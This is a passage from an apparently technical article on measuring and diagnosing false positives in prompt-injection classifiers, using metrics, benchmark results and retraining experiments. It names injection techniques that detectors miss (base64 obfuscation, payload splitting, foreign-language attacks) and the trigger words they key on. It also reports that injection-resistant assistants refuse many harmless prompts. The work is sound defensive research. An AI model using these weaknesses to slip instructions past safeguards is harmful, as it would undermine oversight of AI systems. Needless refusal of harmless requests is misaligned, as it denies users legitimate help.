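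The 90/10 classifier still flags more than a fifth of benign inputs, but its F1 has risen from 89.4% to 98.1%, and it now beats the 50/50 classifier on accuracy and F1. A threshold of 0.5 minimises its total errors on data with 90% attacks, which is the proportion in the test set.

Accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs let through, weighted by class size. Only 10% of the inputs here are benign, so a false-positive rate of 22% lowers accuracy by just 2.2 percentage points. Precision is high because there can be at most 100 false positives, compared with 888 correct flags. Even if the classifier flagged every benign input, its precision would be about 90%. F1 is also high because it combines precision with recall, and over-flagging raises recall.

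F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* points out. If benign inputs were the positive class, the 90/10 classifier's F1 on the attack-heavy test set would be 82%, not 98%.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give a more extreme example with 91 patients and 9 healthy people. A classifier that detects 90 of the patients but calls all nine healthy people sick has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 95%. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells:

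MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and is −0.03 in their example. It helps identify a classifier that has learned nothing about the negative class, but it is less useful for the milder fault of over-flagging. On the attack-heavy test set, the MCC is 0.80 for the 90/10 classifier and 0.72 for the 50/50 classifier, so it also ranks the over-flagging classifier higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign inputs let through, is 88% for the 90/10 classifier and 93% for the 50/50 classifier, whatever the class ratio of the test set. It does not show which kind of error dominates, so the two error rates are still needed.

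Two of the four checks also fail to show the over-flagging on this test set. The classifier flags 91.0% of the inputs, barely more than the 90% that are attacks, and McNemar's test gives χ² = 10²/34 = 2.9, or p = 0.09. For the 50/50 classifier, whose error rates are equal, the test would show a large excess of misses. The example on caret's help page, with 258 positives and 86 negatives, has the same problem. Its 27 misses and 32 false positives don't differ significantly under McNemar's test (p = 0.52), although the false-positive rate is 37% and the miss rate is 10%.

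If the classes differ in size, one should compare the rates instead of the counts. False positives and misses come from separate groups of inputs, so the ordinary test for two proportions applies:

z = (FPR − miss rate) / √(e(1 − e)(1/N_benign + 1/N_attack))

Here e is the share of all inputs the classifier gets wrong. For 22 errors among 100 benign inputs and 12 among 900 attacks, z is 10.8, far above the 1.96 needed for significance. The average of the classifier's recall and false-positive rate estimates the share of inputs it would flag on a balanced test set, which is again 60%.

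Papers that omit the confusion matrix often report precision, recall and the class sizes, from which a reader can work out the false-positive rate. With π as the share of attacks in the test set:

FPR = recall × [(1 − precision)/precision] × [π/(1 − π)]

A precision of 97.6% and a recall of 98.7% look excellent, but with 90% attacks they imply a false-positive rate of 22%.

### The flag-everything baseline

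A classifier's F1 means little unless it is compared with the F1 of a rule that flags every input. That rule has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of attacks, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 2% when attacks make up 1% of the test set, 67% when they make up half, and 95% when they make up 90%. On the BIPIA rows, 99.3% of which are attacks, it would be 99.6%.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging everything maximizes expected F1 when a classifier has no information. Suppose a of n inputs are attacks and the classifier gives every input the same score. If it flags c inputs, its expected F1 is 2c(a/n)/(a + c), which increases with c however rare attacks are. They also proved that the threshold that maximizes F1 for a calibrated classifier is half the maximum F1. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold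 can never exceed 0.5, so maximizing F1 would be a poor way to set the threshold for a team that considers false positives worse than misses.

On Akhi's test set, the baseline has an F1 of 79.5%, which is higher than that of Akhi's own classifier. The deepset classifier's F1 is only 3.5 points above the baseline's, which is a warning sign even without the confusion matrix. The baseline has the lowest accuracy, at 66.0%, compared with 73.0% for deepset and 75.5% for Akhi's classifier.

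### How many benign inputs a test set needs

The precision of an estimated false-positive rate depends on the number of benign inputs in the test set, so adding attacks does not improve it. The table shows 95% intervals for several numbers of benign inputs.

| Benign inputs | Interval if about 22% are flagged | Interval if 1% are flagged | Upper limit if none are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% to 51% | – | 31% |
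| 100 | 15% to 31% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 20% to 25% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 21% to 23% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.04% |

A test with 100 benign inputs is enough to reveal a false-positive rate of 22%, but not to confirm a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the test has a 37% chance of producing no false positives. Jacob and colleagues compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To show that a classifier's rate is below that, using a two-sided 95% confidence interval, a team would need about 3,700 benign inputs without a single false positive.

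These numbers assume the inputs are independent. A hundred paraphrases of one email contain much less information than a hundred different emails, and tool outputs from the same task are also related. Liu allowed for this by resampling whole tasks to get an interval for the share of agent tasks a detector would stop. For ProtectAI's second detector, the interval was 60% to 78%.

The intervals also apply only to a single trained model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same DeBERTa-v3 classifier five times with different random seeds and tested it on 872 benign prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. The classifier flagged 31.4% of these prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points between runs. The sampling error for 872 prompts is only about 3 points either way, so a team that retrains its classifier should expect the rate to change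 by more than that.

A confidence interval for the false positive rate applies only to the kinds of benign input in the test set. The deepset classifier flagged none of the 56 legitimate prompts in the test portion of deepset's own dataset, which puts the upper limit of the interval at 6.4%. But it flagged 79.4% of Akhi's benign prompts.

### Why Akhi's classifier misses attacks

Akhi's results are not evidence for or against the idea that attack-heavy training data causes over-flagging, because the training set was nearly balanced. It was 47.5% attacks, which changes the log-odds by only −0.10. The test set was 66% attacks and the classifier's errors were mostly missed attacks, but the class ratio of a test set has no influence on a classifier that has already been trained.

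The misses come from the three attack types left out of training: obfuscation (such as encoding instructions in base64), payload splitting (dividing an instruction between two variables), and attacks in other languages. These make up 488 of the 811 test attacks. In a repeat of the experiment with three training runs, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on but only 18.2% of the obfuscated attacks. Obfuscated attacks made up about nine in ten of its misses. It caught 88.1% of the split payloads, so some unfamiliar attacks were similar enough to familiar ones for it to detect.

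Training on more of the same data did not improve accuracy, which was 76.2% with a quarter of the training set and 75.5% with all of it. But when Akhi added 24 obfuscated and split attacks, accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and all the benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

The added attacks also made the classifier flag more harmless encoded and split prompts, which this test could not detect because none of its benign prompts were in those formats. Akhi wrote 200 further prompts in new encodings and split formats, half of them harmless. After the addition, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 8.0% to 90.7% for encoded prompts and from 23.3% to 64.7% for split ones. Adding 24 attacks to a training set of 4,212 prompts changes the log-odds by only 0.01, so the overall class ratio cannot explain the increase. According to Akhi, the classifier learned to associate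 the formats themselves with attacks because its training data contained no benign prompts in them.

### Errors confined to one kind of input

A single confusion matrix can combine several different faults, and repeating the checks for each kind of input helps separate them. The deepset classifier missed no attacks but produced 332 false positives. Of these, 322 were prompts that combine a task with a quoted document, and the classifier flagged every benign prompt of that kind. It flagged only 10 of the other 96 benign prompts, and seven of those 10 were in foreign languages. The errors are concentrated in one kind of input, although the totals alone could suggest a threshold that is too low for every input. The overall false positive rate of 79.4% depends mainly on how many prompts with quoted documents Akhi included.

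Liu found a similar split in ProtectAI's second detector. It flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a harmless tool output confirming a password change. JasperLS, by contrast, flagged 99.9% of general benign text and 78.5% of AgentDojo outputs, so its over-flagging is not limited to one format.

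A prompt's topic can matter as much as its format. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa-v3 classifier had an F1 of 98.8% and flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, but it flagged nearly a third of benign prompts about security and related topics. Their training set was 53% attacks, which shifts the log-odds by only 0.12 from a balanced set. A keyword filter that caught 3.5% of attacks flagged 22.9% of a larger set of benign prompts on these topics, so vocabulary alone is evidently enough to cause many false positives.

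Pooling can even create a pattern that none of the parts has. Shire and Kim tested a smaller model, DistilBERT, on 250 attacks and 250 benign texts from each of four fields:

| Field | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Law | 25.4% | 0.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Code | 2.9% | 56.5% |
| All four | 7.4% | 14.3% |

Almost all the false positives are legal texts, and almost all the misses are attacks phrased as code. The combined figures don't show this pattern and suggest a mediocre classifier that confuses attacks with benign text in both directions. Raising the threshold would probably reduce the false positives on legal texts but let through more of the code attacks. The false positive rate on legal texts is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points between training runs.

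### What each pattern suggests

The table lists the likely explanations for each pattern. Several causes can produce the same matrix, so readers cannot identify the cause from the matrix alone.

| Pattern | Example | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Many false positives and few misses, for all kinds of input | The 90/10 classifier (22.1% and 1.3%) | An attack-heavy training set, or a threshold that is too low for another reason |
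| Many misses and few false positives | Akhi's classifier (34.3% and 5.7%) | Attack types missing from the training set, a mostly benign training set, or a threshold that is too high |
| Both rates high, for all kinds of input | The worked example with class means only two standard deviations apart (15.9% each after 50/50 training) | Scores that separate attacks from benign inputs poorly, which no threshold can fix |
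| Both rates high, but on different kinds of input | DistilBERT on legal texts and code, as tested by Shire and Kim | Separate gaps in the training data |
| False positives confined to one kind of input | ProtectAI's second detector on tool outputs, as tested by Liu | Too few benign training examples with that format, topic or vocabulary |

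## Testing whether the class ratio is the cause

An attack-heavy training set should produce many false positives and few misses, but at least four other faults can produce the same confusion matrix:

- Some words or formats are common in attacks and almost absent from the benign training examples.
- One source supplies most of the attacks, and the classifier learns to recognise that source.
- Some benign training examples carry the label "attack".
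- The benign inputs in use are unlike the benign inputs in training.

These faults often accompany a skewed ratio, since a developer who gathered few benign examples probably gathered few kinds of them. The remedies differ, because a higher threshold corrects a shift that comes from the class ratio but may do little for a classifier that treats the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

### Overall skew and skew within a feature

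A dataset can contain too many attacks overall, or too many among the examples that share some feature, such as a word, a format or a source. An overall excess adds the same constant to the log-odds of every input. An excess among examples that share a feature distorts the evidence from that feature, which changes the scores only of inputs that have it.

Suppose that "ignore" occurs in 30% of real attacks and 1% of real benign inputs. The word should then add ln 30 = 3.40 to the log-odds of a prompt that contains it. If only 0.1% of the benign training examples contain it, the classifier learns a value of ln 300 = 5.70, which is 2.30 too high. Now compare two prompts. One is a harmless question about which compiler warnings to ignore, and the rest of its text has evidence of −4.5. The other is an attack without the word, with total evidence of +0.5. Their scores depend on the training data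 as follows:

| Training data | Harmless prompt with "ignore" | Attack without "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50, word at its real frequency | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 90/10, word at its real frequency | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 50/50, word too rare in benign examples | 0.77 | 0.62 |

After 90/10 training, the classifier flags both prompts at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.9 separates them again. If the word is instead too rare in the benign examples, the harmless prompt scores higher than the attack, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the harmless prompt. Balancing the dataset by deleting attacks at random would not fix this, because the word would still be 300 times as common in the remaining attacks as in the benign examples.

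A developer who knew about the fault could subtract 2.30 from the log-odds of every prompt with the word. But the developer would have to know every such word and format, and Shire and Kim warn that attackers could exploit a threshold that depends on structure they control.

*Change is Hard* (2023), a study of changes between training and test data, draws the same distinction formally. Class imbalance biases a term that depends only on the class, while a spurious correlation biases a term that depends on an attribute of the input. The paper treats attributes that are absent from training as a separate problem. An attack classifier has this problem when its input is a kind of benign text that was not in its training data. The prior-shift formula then gives no prediction because there are no training examples to count.

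Mislabelling causes over-flagging mostly when it is concentrated in one kind of benign text. If 5% of all benign examples are mislabelled at random, a well-fitted classifier gives ordinary benign text a score of about 0.05, far below the threshold. But if most of the benign security questions are mislabelled, the classifier will flag security questions, because the labels are again skewed within a feature.

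### Identity terms in toxic comments

Researchers found this problem in toxicity detection well before anyone built prompt-injection classifiers. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

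The class ratio can't explain those scores, because it favoured the benign class. Only 9.6% of the comments in a test set sampled from the same data were toxic, which should lower the log-odds of every score by 2.24 compared with balanced classes. But the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, nearly 60% of the comments containing the word were toxic.

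Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained the over-represented terms and were almost certainly harmless. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages instead. Both additions changed the class ratio by the same small amount, about 0.04 in log-odds. They measured bias by summing the gaps between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The sum was 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 with the random passages and 52.9 with the targeted ones. AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96.

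The same control would work for an attack classifier. If adding random benign text to the training data reduces over-flagging as much as adding benign text that contains the suspect words, the words are probably not the main cause.

Dixon and colleagues also showed that AUC can hide this kind of bias. In a simulation with three groups of comments, the AUC was 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for all of them together, because the classifier gave one group higher scores whether or not its comments were toxic. An AUC calculated only on prompts containing "ignore" could therefore be high even if the classifier scores all of them too high. Comparing benign prompts that contain the word with attacks that don't is more informative. The follow-up by Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, offers several measures that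 compare groups' score distributions without fixing a threshold.

### What the tests can distinguish

| Test | If the overall ratio is the cause | If something else is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold sweep | A higher threshold removes most of the excess false positives and still catches most attacks | Every threshold that catches most attacks also flags many benign inputs |
| Histogram of log-odds by class | Both classes sit too high by the same amount | A separate cluster of benign inputs scores as high as the attacks |
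| False-positive rate by source, topic and word | Higher in every group, most of all in groups near the boundary | High in a few groups and normal in the rest |
| Removing suspect words | Few verdicts change | Many false positives disappear |
| Retraining at several ratios | Log-odds follow ln[π/(1 − π)] and AUC stays the same | Over-flagging persists after balanced training |

Several of these outcomes have more than one explanation, so a team should run more than one test.

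### Threshold sweeps and score histograms

A threshold sweep is the easiest test because it needs no retraining. The test set must include the kinds of benign input that users complain about, or the sweep won't reveal the over-flagging. For a classifier trained on 90% attacks, the threshold with the fewest total errors on a balanced test set should be near 0.9, or closer to 1 if the network is overconfident.

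A sweep can succeed even when the class ratio isn't the cause. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign emails. It scores overlapping 15-word windows and uses the highest score for the whole document, so a longer document has more chances of a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 6.4% of benign documents with 20 words and every benign document with 2,000 words. Its AUC was at least 0.998 at every length, so a higher threshold for long documents would remove most of the false positives. A team that tested only long documents could mistake this length effect for a class-ratio effect.

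A histogram of the scores for benign inputs shows whether the false positives are borderline. In the earlier worked example with 90/10 training, 42% of benign inputs score between 0.1 and 0.9, and only 7% score above 0.9. About 70% of the false positives lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If a classifier instead associates some feature with attacks, benign inputs with that feature may score close to 1, separate from the others.

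Overconfidence can make this contrast harder to see. If a network triples all the log-odds in the worked example, only 14% of benign inputs score between 0.1 and 0.9, and the histogram has two peaks even though the class ratio is the only cause of the over-flagging. Plotting log-odds instead of scores avoids most of this problem, because the benign inputs then form a single peak, even if overconfidence stretches it.

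### Sources, topics and words

Comparing false-positive rates between groups of benign inputs is useful, but a constant shift can raise the rate much more in some groups than in others. Suppose ordinary emails have average evidence of −9 and harmless security questions have −1.5, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. Changing the training mix from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.2% for the emails and from 31% to 59% for the security questions. Uneven rates alone therefore don't rule out the class ratio as the cause.

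Changing one feature of a prompt and testing it again gives clearer evidence. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed three words typical of attacks from each of 113 benign prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that each of five detectors flagged before and after the removal, and the share it flagged in a separate set of ordinary benign prompts.

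| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues take the drops as evidence that these words cause the detectors to flag prompts. This is convincing for ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard 2, which flagged far fewer prompts without the words. The deepset detector flagged only one fewer. It also flagged two-thirds of the ordinary prompts, so its main fault must be something else.

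Removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which may itself affect the score. Li and colleagues also describe a test that avoids this by comparing a benign prompt with two altered copies, one with an attack word such as "sudo" inserted and one with an unrelated technical term of similar length. If only the attack word raises the score, the word is responsible. A flagging rate that rises with the number of attack words is weaker evidence that the words are responsible. For example, *Safety Reconstructed* reports that the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

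The effect of words such as "override" on refusals can depend on the topic. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two defences that fine-tune the assistant itself to resist injections. StruQ refused 70–71% of harmless samples containing such words, whatever the topic. SecAlign refused 3.3–6.7% of them on general topics but 45–65% on security topics. Testing the words only in general text would have missed most of SecAlign's errors.

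Position in the prompt can matter as well. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ. The model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% without StruQ. This is probably because attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt.

To test whether a classifier depends on the source of a text, a developer can leave one source out of training and use it as the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with logistic regressions trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The AUC over all sources fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the classifier ranked texts less accurately, and a new threshold could not have restored the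 original performance.

A second classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the attack classifier, 14 lost more than half their weight when a single dataset was left out, and most of those traced back to datasets with only one class. But removing all 14 features hardly changed the AUC, so *When Benchmarks Lie* does not conclude that they caused the drop. Reweighting the classes changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the dataset was already nearly balanced.

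### Retraining at several class ratios

Retraining is the most direct test of the class ratio, but it takes the most compute. A team with enough data might train on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign examples, then on 1,500 and 500, then on 1,800 and 200, drawing each class at random from the same pool every time so that only the ratio changes. If the class ratio is the cause, the log-odds of the attack label will be about 1.10 higher in the 75/25 run than in the balanced run, and 2.20 higher in the 90/10 run. The rise should be similar for attacks and for every group of benign inputs. If a classifier still over-flags after balanced training, the ratio can't be the main cause.

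With the total fixed, the benign examples drop from 1,000 to 200, so the classifier is also trained on fewer kinds of benign text. An extra run with 200 attacks and 200 benign examples helps separate this effect from that of the class ratio. If that run over-flags as much as the one with 1,800 attacks and 200 benign examples, the shortage of benign text is the more likely cause.

Each ratio also needs several training runs. If runs vary as much as Shire and Kim found for DeBERTa-v3, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between two five-run averages could easily be due to chance.

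### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, is a good case for these tests because its training set is nearly balanced overall, with attacks making up 53% of the 27,093 prompts. The researchers trained three detectors on these prompts: DeBERTa-v3, the smaller DistilBERT, and a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. They also tested two released models that specialise in prompt injection, ProtectAI's second detector and DeBERTa-PI, and two with broader safety purposes, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B.

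The benchmark includes 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of chatbot prompts and instructions. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, without regard to whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 specially, in categories such as attack analysis and role-play fiction. The results at a threshold of 0.5 are:

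| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test set | Outside prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.8% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 90.4% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 56.9% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 53.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% |

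Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold at which a detector they had trained would reach an F1 of at least 0.95 and flag no more than 10% of the outside prompts. No such threshold existed for any of the three detectors in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90.5%, even with no false positives. A team that can tolerate more missed attacks can choose a threshold that flags fewer harmless prompts. DistilBERT's false-positive rate across all 1,472 harmless prompts could be cut to 5% with a recall of 79%, although finding that threshold required the labels of the test prompts.

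The score histogram also differs from what a skewed ratio would produce. In one DeBERTa-v3 run, 62.8% of the harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less, 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, and only 5% scored in between. The threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five runs, but the error rates barely depended on it because so few scores lay between those values.

Shire and Kim also tried temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by the same positive number to make a network less overconfident. It halved the calibration error but left the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, because this division can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

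Shire and Kim next added 419 hard negatives to the training set, which were harmless prompts in the same style as the specially written test prompts. DeBERTa-v3's flagging rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the outside prompts. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the outside ones, and the second drop was small enough to be variation between runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives gave similar results on the outside prompts. Adding 419 benign examples changes the log-odds by only about 0.03, so the improvement on the written prompts must come from the content of the added examples. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives drawn from the outside collections.

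Instruction-like phrasing accounts for part of the remaining over-flagging. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the outside prompts with constructions such as "act as a" or "run the following script", and 24.7% of the others. It flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Of the three sources, only LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied no benign training examples, which suggests that unfamiliar benign text also contributes.

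Mislabelled test prompts are not a plausible explanation for the over-flagging. Two annotators independently judged whether 200 of the harmless prompts were benign, and they agreed on 199. The first annotator considered all but three of the 200 clearly benign.

Shire and Kim think the detectors probably learned words and structures that accompany attacks in the training data, but they call this a hypothesis. Their only direct evidence comes from the logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. Words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" pushed its scores strongly towards "attack". It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking. Shire and Kim have not examined what the two neural networks learned.

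Writing style may also contribute to the over-flagging. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every benign training example, so these detectors may score prompts in people's own words as less benign than they are.

### False positives on Wikipedia text

A classifier trained on a balanced dataset can also severely over-flag documents from a single source. Szczepaniak and colleagues fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on 15,996 attacks and 16,002 benign documents. They made each attack by inserting a malicious instruction into the middle of an ordinary document. The documents in both classes came from the same eight collections, which included emails, Wikipedia articles and chatbot instructions, so a document's source should have been of little use in predicting its label.

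Some of the inserted instructions were meant to take effect immediately, and others only after a later trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 after each pass through the training data.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign Wikipedia texts flagged | 0% | 0% | 31% | 47% |
| Immediate attacks in Wikipedia texts flagged | – | 25% | 60% | 80% |
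| Delayed attacks in Wikipedia texts flagged | – | 33% | 64% | 76% |
| F1 on the whole test set | 24.0% | 93.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |

The false-positive rate stayed at or below 3% for every collection except Wikipedia. A skewed overall ratio would have affected other collections too, and this training set had no overall skew. After one training pass, the classifier missed most of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia articles. With further training it caught many more, but mainly because it flagged more Wikipedia text in general. F1 improved slightly with each pass, so a developer selecting by F1 would have chosen the version that flagged nearly half of all harmless Wikipedia texts.

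PIGuard developed the same fault when Szczepaniak and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data, flagging 39% of benign Wikipedia texts after three passes. A logistic regression on the activations of an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 0.3% of them and caught every attack in Wikipedia text. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore suspect that fine-tuning the whole encoder, rather than the data, causes the fault.

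Truncation is another possible cause. The encoders process at most 256 tokens of each document, so some long articles may have lost their malicious instruction, leaving harmless text labeled as an attack. But the logistic regression had the same limit and missed none of the Wikipedia attacks, which makes truncation less likely to be the cause.

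## Changing the ratio of attacks to benign examples in training

If the tests suggest that the class ratio is causing the over-flagging, a developer can retrain after dropping attacks, repeating benign examples, changing the loss or collecting more benign text. A training set with 9,000 attacks and 1,000 benign examples adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log-odds of every score, compared with a balanced set. Most of these methods can remove the full 2.20 in theory, but those that add no new data usually achieve little more than raising the threshold would.

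### What each method does to the 10,000 examples

Dropping attacks, or undersampling, means deleting 8,000 of the 9,000 at random. Training takes a fifth of the time, but the classifier trains on fewer kinds of attack. If 20 of the attacks use some unusual encoding, there is a 9% chance of deleting all of them, and if only five do, the chance is 55%. This could be a serious loss, since as few as 24 added attacks made a large difference to what Akhi's classifier caught. The loss is smaller if a template generated most of the attacks, because many of them will be nearly identical.

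Oversampling, here by including each benign example nine times, keeps every attack and gives a training set of 18,000 examples, but it adds no new benign text. In three passes through the data the classifier sees each benign prompt 27 times, and it may memorise those prompts instead of learning what benign text has in common. Developers also have to set the test data aside before making the copies, because otherwise the same prompt can end up in both training and test data, and the measured false-positive rate will be too low. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* estimates that 37% of applications of SMOTE, a method that interpolates new examples, resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

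Weighting the loss means multiplying the loss of each benign example by nine. This gives the same total loss as including nine copies of each, without lengthening training. However, the balance between the two classes varies widely between batches. About 19% of random batches of 16 contain no benign examples, so they push all scores up. In a batch with three benign examples, those three carry 68% of the weight. This variation can make training unstable, although larger batches reduce it. An attack mislabeled as benign also gets nine times the influence, as it would with nine copies.

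Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, reduces the loss of examples the classifier already gets right. If q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q

When γ is 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Raising γ to 2 reduces the loss of an attack scored 0.9 from 0.105 to 0.001, but reduces the loss of a benign prompt with the same score only from 2.30 to 1.87. If the classifier gave all 10,000 examples a score of 0.9, the attacks would account for 29% of the total cross-entropy but only 0.5% of the total focal loss.

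Focal loss alone doesn't correct the skew from an attack-heavy dataset at a threshold of 0.5. For a group of similar prompts of which 90% are attacks, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.9 and focal loss at about 0.69. For a group with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, both are lowest at 0.5. A well-fitted classifier's scores therefore move towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the classifier flags the same prompts as before. Adding class weights to the focal loss does move scores across 0.5. However, the scores no longer estimate the share of attacks, so a developer can't correct them by just adding a constant to the log-odds.

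Collecting 8,000 more benign examples is the only one of these methods that teaches the classifier more about benign text. Each doubling of the benign examples lowers the log-odds of an attack by ln 2 = 0.69, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 helps as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. Collection takes time, may raise privacy problems, and works only if the new text resembles what the classifier will screen. For example, adding chatbot questions to an email classifier's training data would balance the numbers but teach it little about email.

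| Method | Attacks | Benign examples | Removed from the log-odds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.20 | Less variety among attacks |
| Repeat benign examples | 9,000 | 1,000, nine copies each | 2.20 | Memorised duplicates |
| Weight the loss | 9,000 | 1,000, each with a weight of 9 | 2.20, possibly less after long training | Unstable training |
| Focal loss without class weights | 9,000 | 1,000 | No fixed amount, and no change at a threshold of 0.5 | Distorted scores |
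| Collect benign text | 9,000 | 9,000 | 2.20 | Time, money and privacy |

### Why a 50/50 mix is not neutral

Balancing the training set removes only part of the error. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, the 90/10 classifier's log-odds are too high by 6.79, and balancing reduces the excess to 4.60. In the earlier worked example, precision at that attack rate rises only from 4% to 12%.

Training on a 50/50 mix therefore assumes something about the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. If 1% of inputs in deployment are attacks, then by Elkan's theorem a threshold of 0.5 after balanced training is right only if a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Some teams would accept that ratio, but they should choose it deliberately.

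Removing the whole 6.79 by changing the training data is impractical, because a developer would have to keep only 10 of the 9,000 attacks or repeat every benign example 891 times. *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal* (Maloof, 2003) describes the same difficulty in a project to find rooftops in aerial images, where the data contained 781 rooftops and 17,048 other shapes. Making rooftops 90% of the training set would have taken about 196 copies of each rooftop.

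### Resampling compared with moving the threshold

Maloof used the rooftop data to test whether resampling does anything that moving the threshold can't. Maloof trained one set of classifiers on progressively fewer non-rooftops and another on progressively more copies of the rooftops, then plotted recall against false-positive rate for both sets and for a single classifier with a moving threshold. The three curves were almost identical for naive Bayes, and similar but less close for C5.0, a decision-tree program.

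Elkan's argument about Bayesian classifiers predicts the naive Bayes result. C5.0 is a better test because it builds a different tree for each training set, yet its curves still stayed close together. However, neither method is a neural network.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found the same equivalence in the logistic regressions mentioned earlier. One of their datasets described 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant. A model trained on the original data found only about 30% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing the training data raised this to roughly 70–75%, and so did lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. The two remedies also produced similar numbers of false positives, and the AUC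 was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

Their simulations also measured how far balancing shifts the scores. The table compares the correction the class-ratio formula predicts with the median correction the balanced models needed on new data.

| Share of positives in the original data | Predicted correction to the log-odds | Median correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
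| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

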